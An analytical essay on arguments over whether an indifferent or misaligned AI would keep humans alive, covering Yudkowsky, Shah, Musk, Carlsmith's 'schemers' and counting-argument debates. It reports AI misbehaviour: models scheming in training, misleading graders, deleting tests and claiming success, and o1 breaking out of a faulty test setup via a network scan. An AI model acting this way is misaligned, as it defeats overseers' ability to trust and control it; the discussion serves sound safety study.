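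The investor can decide to sell his deuterium derivatives, but not what the crisis will do to their price. Similarly, an AI designer can choose her goal and the training she will use, but what the system learns from that training is a matter of fact that she has to predict. Wanting the design to work gives her no reason to think it will, so she has to make that prediction as dispassionately as she would predict the weather.

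Yudkowsky recognized cases of partial control, and most real engineering is like that. In his conversation with Shah, he said that the less people understand, the less able they are to force an outcome. Designers who can't say how their systems work can therefore take little comfort from these cases.

### Alchemists and mechanisms

By 2021 Yudkowsky had a version of the argument that depends less on psychology. He compared optimistic AI researchers to alchemists who want a metal as shiny as gold, as hard as steel and able to heal itself like flesh. They can keep believing in such a metal as long as they don't know what makes gold shine or flesh heal. Once they learn, they may find that the structure that produces one property rules out another.

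Shah had imagined an AI that learns to reason about science by training on text, and Yudkowsky asked him what would be going on inside it. Human scientists pursue a goal when they do this work. They build an explanation, find where it fails and change it until the errors go away. Yudkowsky suspected that people who pictured an AI making predictions without pursuing goals had not pictured how it would make them. He concluded that any consistent, reasonable story about mechanisms gives a less optimistic forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata", which means listing the features you would like and assuming you can have them all.

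Shah said he didn't understand why that would be true of *any* consistent, reasonable story. He also denied that he was combining wishes, and said he was reasoning about which behaviour training would select for. He thought the disagreement might be over whether such arguments are more or less trustworthy than arguments about internal mechanisms. He most wanted to know why a capable AI would be pursuing a bad goal in the first place. The answers he got often seemed circular to him, because they described what a capable AI would do *given* a bad goal.

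Yudkowsky later gave two reasons for this. The first is that training produces a system whose aims happen to match the trainers' in the situations it has met, and the match can break down in new ones. Humans, for example, evolved to leave descendants and ended up building Moon rockets. The second is that people make systematic mistakes when they rate an AI's behaviour, so a system that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that misleading the raters works. Both reasons start from causes, as the essay recommends, and someone could assess them without asking what Shah or Yudkowsky hoped for.

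The general claim about mechanisms is harder to defend. Suppose you estimate the chance of getting two features together by multiplying their separate chances. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so you would make the alchemist's mistake and estimate that a quarter are both, when none are. But half are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so you would also estimate that an eighth are both, when the right answer is a quarter, because every number divisible by four is even. The method is too optimistic when the features conflict and too pessimistic when they go together.

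Shah later used these examples to argue that there is no reason to expect the error to favour optimism in general. He also mentioned OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2. People had thought it would need long-term planning, teamwork, a way of coping with hidden information and much else, and that no single method was likely to supply them all, but a fairly standard training method did. But those abilities all help a player to win, and Yudkowsky's doubt is about getting ability and safety together.

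## Would an AI that does not care about people have reason to keep them?

Yudkowsky's main AI example in the essay is about people who expect a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, to keep humans around. They reason that diversity helps creativity and that humans would give the AI a different point of view. They think the AI would therefore keep humans to help it make paperclips, even if it didn't care about them.

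Yudkowsky first grants that the AI would keep humans for their ideas, and asks how they would live. The AI might give them houses with air conditioning. It might also put them in tiny cells on life support and shock them on days when they had too few interesting ideas, or copy their minds onto a small computer and restart them every couple of years. Yudkowsky expects someone to answer that people have better ideas when they are happy. He distrusts that answer because the person giving it, unlike the AI, is looking for a reason why the AI wouldn't torture anyone.

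Yudkowsky then says that the AI wouldn't keep humanity for its ideas at all, because six billion very similar brains are a wasteful way to get variety. He thinks the AI is about as likely to do this as a person is to carefully pick ants off the pavement and keep them in a happy colony so that they can suggest blog comments.

Yudkowsky's last point is that a person who wants humanity to survive tends to stop looking at the first good argument for it. An AI that found a use for humans would keep looking for ways to get more out of the same resources, and might end up keeping 20 people and randomly altering their brain states. He compares expecting mercy from such an AI to expecting it from natural selection, under which old elephants starve when they run out of teeth.

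This last point works against any argument that people would be useful, because such an argument has to show that free and healthy people are the best available means to something else, not just a good one. But the point doesn't apply to an AI that values people for their own sake, as Yudkowsky says he values other sentient beings.

### Markets, simulations and sunlight

A commenter, Yvain, was bothered that markets seem to do what Yudkowsky thinks is nearly impossible. Companies pursue profit, and people end up with nice things. Yvain compared this to ten paperclip maximizers competing to make differently coloured paperclips and producing a utopia. Yvain suspected that demand explained the result, and Yudkowsky agreed. Builders put up houses with air conditioning because people want them and can pay for them.

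Yudkowsky and Soares discuss factory-farmed chickens in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People have no cheaper way to make eggs than to keep hens, so factory farms keep them in whatever conditions produce the most eggs for the money. Breeders have also changed the birds, and some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Chickens can't pay for better treatment, and the pressure for it comes from people who care about them directly.

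Another commenter, steven, thought a paperclip maximizer might spare humans as a precaution, in case someone was running it in a simulation. Someone asked whether steven spent much time making paperclips for the same reason. Steven replied that keeping everyone alive would take very little of the AI's resources, and that minds with human-like goals would probably control more simulations than minds with any one alien goal. This explains why the AI might spare humans even though humans don't make paperclips as a precaution. But the AI would also have to believe that whoever ran the simulation would reward it for sparing people, and it would then have reason to do only as much as the reward required.

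In 2024, some advocates of rapid AI development revived the idea that sparing people would take few resources, arguing that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). If an AI built a shell around the Sun to collect its light, leaving a hole that let sunlight through to Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the total. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he would hardly miss it.

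Humans might offer to trade for the sunlight. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and trades with the other, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the example only covers cases where both countries' workers go on existing, so it doesn't show that an AI would get more from trading with humans than from using their sunlight itself. Similarly, horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay.

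If an AI cares about people even slightly, it matters that keeping them alive would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone's body going. He accepts that an AI that wanted to do this could easily spare the power. He and Soares therefore also need to claim, as they do in *Resources for Chapter 5*, that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

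### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk thinks curiosity would give an AI a reason to keep people around. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted his theory that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies.

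In *Elon Musk* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Musk about the theory. Musk said that an AI that wiped out humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and would lose the chance to see how people develop. He said Mars is boring by comparison because it is a bunch of rocks. Patel asked why the AI wouldn't be more interested in whatever it could turn people into, and suggested that it could make a million varieties of robot. Musk's argument compared people only with rocks and identical robots, so it didn't answer Patel's question.

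Patel also pointed out that humans want to understand the universe but haven't spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees. He returned to the comparison in an interview broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, he expects a superintelligence to watch humans from a distance, much as humans watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

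This closely resembles the paperclip example, where variety was also the reason for keeping people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest testing such arguments on a goal that sounds less noble, such as symmetry. Humans are symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but an AI that loved symmetry could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. If it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. Likewise, a curious AI could probably learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone.

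Musk could say that his AI would be curious about what becomes of the people alive now if nobody interferes with them, and such an AI might well protect them. But its makers would have to give it that particular interest, because a general curiosity about the universe wouldn't produce it. Musk seems to see this, since he told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." He also said that these were only probabilities and that trying was better than not trying, which is reasonable but gives little ground for confidence.

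An AI's curiosity might not last, either. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then fill all the other galaxies with the best one. It would explore only because information was useful, and it would stop once more information wasn't worth the resources needed to get it.

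They also doubt that xAI can choose what Grok cares about. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes how Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations when it had an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The episode is good evidence that a developer can badly misjudge the effect of an instruction, but weaker evidence about what extended training could achieve.

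### The ten-bit calculation

Yudkowsky also doubts, on more general grounds, that an indifferent AI would treat people well. If a good result takes *k* bits to specify, an unrelated process has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of producing it, or 1 in 1,024 for ten bits. If human survival takes ten bits and good living conditions take ten more, the chance of getting both is about one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the process has no connection with human values. Suppose instead that a partial connection supplies eight of the ten bits. That leaves two bits to luck, so the chance of a good result is 1 in 4. If a good result takes 20 bits, the same eight leave 12 to luck, and the chance is 1 in 4,096. How much a partial connection helps therefore depends on how many bits it leaves out.

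It also assumes that the possible outcomes are equally likely, so each further bit halves the chance. This fails when one cause produces several of the requirements. Parents who love their child will usually provide food, medicine and company, so multiplying three small probabilities would underestimate the chance of all three. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would probably meet many of the requirements at once, and most of the uncertainty would be about whether it cared.

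In 2008, one commenter questioned whether an AI would lack a connection to people, since people will make it and it will share much of their causal history. The commenter noted that a copy of a human brain running on a computer would start out as a particular person, and even an ordinary program would start out as the sort of code that humans write. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is whether people succeed in shaping the AI's goals, and he acknowledged that they might have only partial control. A few months later, in "Value is Fragile", he argued that losing one important part of human values could ruin nearly everything. If that is right, getting most of the AI's goals right may be worth very little.

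### Counting the goals an AI could have

Later writers applied similar reasoning to AI training. Carlsmith, for example, wrote a report on "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue their own goals later. A schemer could have almost any goal, but an AI that honestly does what its trainers want needs a fairly specific one. By this reasoning, there are in some sense more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

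Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They consider a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums, which allows about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> ways of assigning sums to pairs. Of the assignments that get the 992 examples right, so few also get more than half of the other problems right that standard mathematical software can't calculate the share. Yet networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

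Bad networks are possible. Researchers have deliberately produced some that are nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and these lie close to the good networks that training normally finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that training heavily favours some outcomes, so counting the possible outcomes of each kind doesn't show how likely each kind is. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way, and nobody has designed training to give every outcome an equal chance. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

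Commenters replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Far more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so this count does predict that networks will learn to add. But the simplest goal that fits the training may be a bad one, so the count doesn't predict that networks will learn good goals. A capable schemer would also give the right answers whatever its goal, so right answers couldn't show which goal it had.

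Another commenter described an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although a vast number of strange rules would have fitted those games too. This result is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but the AI was much too simple to scheme. The addition example is also limited, because anyone can check a sum.

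*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to question what "equal weight" means. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is drawn at random from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? If you choose the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, so the question has no answer until someone says how the line is chosen.

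A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any set of possible goals unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily. The author still thinks that counting possibilities gives some evidence, which is a milder view than Belrose and Pope's. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

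Yudkowsky and Soares still argue by counting possibilities, writing that there are "too many ways for AIs to perform well in training" and too few that avoid catastrophe. This is a fair reply to someone who expects kindness from an arbitrary mind, the view Yudkowsky criticized in 2008. But the AIs that companies now build are not arbitrary, so the details of their training matter more.

### What models get from people

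In the essay, Yudkowsky warns against expecting nice results from "a process not shaped by human niceness". That description only partly fits how companies make language models. They first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Then people or computer programs grade the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human preferences can influence both stages.

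Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that AIs are much more like us than Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds suggests, because few ways of training a powerful mind work well and few large sources of data exist apart from human writing. Pope adds that it is easier to teach a model a goal when the data has many examples of people pursuing it. The data has many examples of people acting on human values and hardly any of people trying to fill the universe with paperclips.

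Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor of birds doesn't become a bird. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and flattery, and a good predictor has to learn those too. So the text can give a model detailed knowledge of what people consider kind without making it act kindly. Whether it acts kindly depends largely on the grading, and a model can learn to exploit its graders' mistakes. Patel raised this problem with Musk, saying that a model can delete the test meant to check its code and then report success. Musk answered that reality is the best check, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that a model could still fool people about what it had done.

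In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. But tests of existing models do give evidence about what grading teaches. Yudkowsky recounts a 2024 security test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a piece of software, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found another flaw in the testing setup, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that reinforced whatever reasoning reached correct answers, and so taught the model to notice errors and look for other routes.

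The incident suggests that grading can lead a model to pursue a result in ways its testers never planned. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep people around, because getting past a broken test doesn't show indifference to human life, and o1 was far from having the paperclip maximizer's power to do without people altogether.
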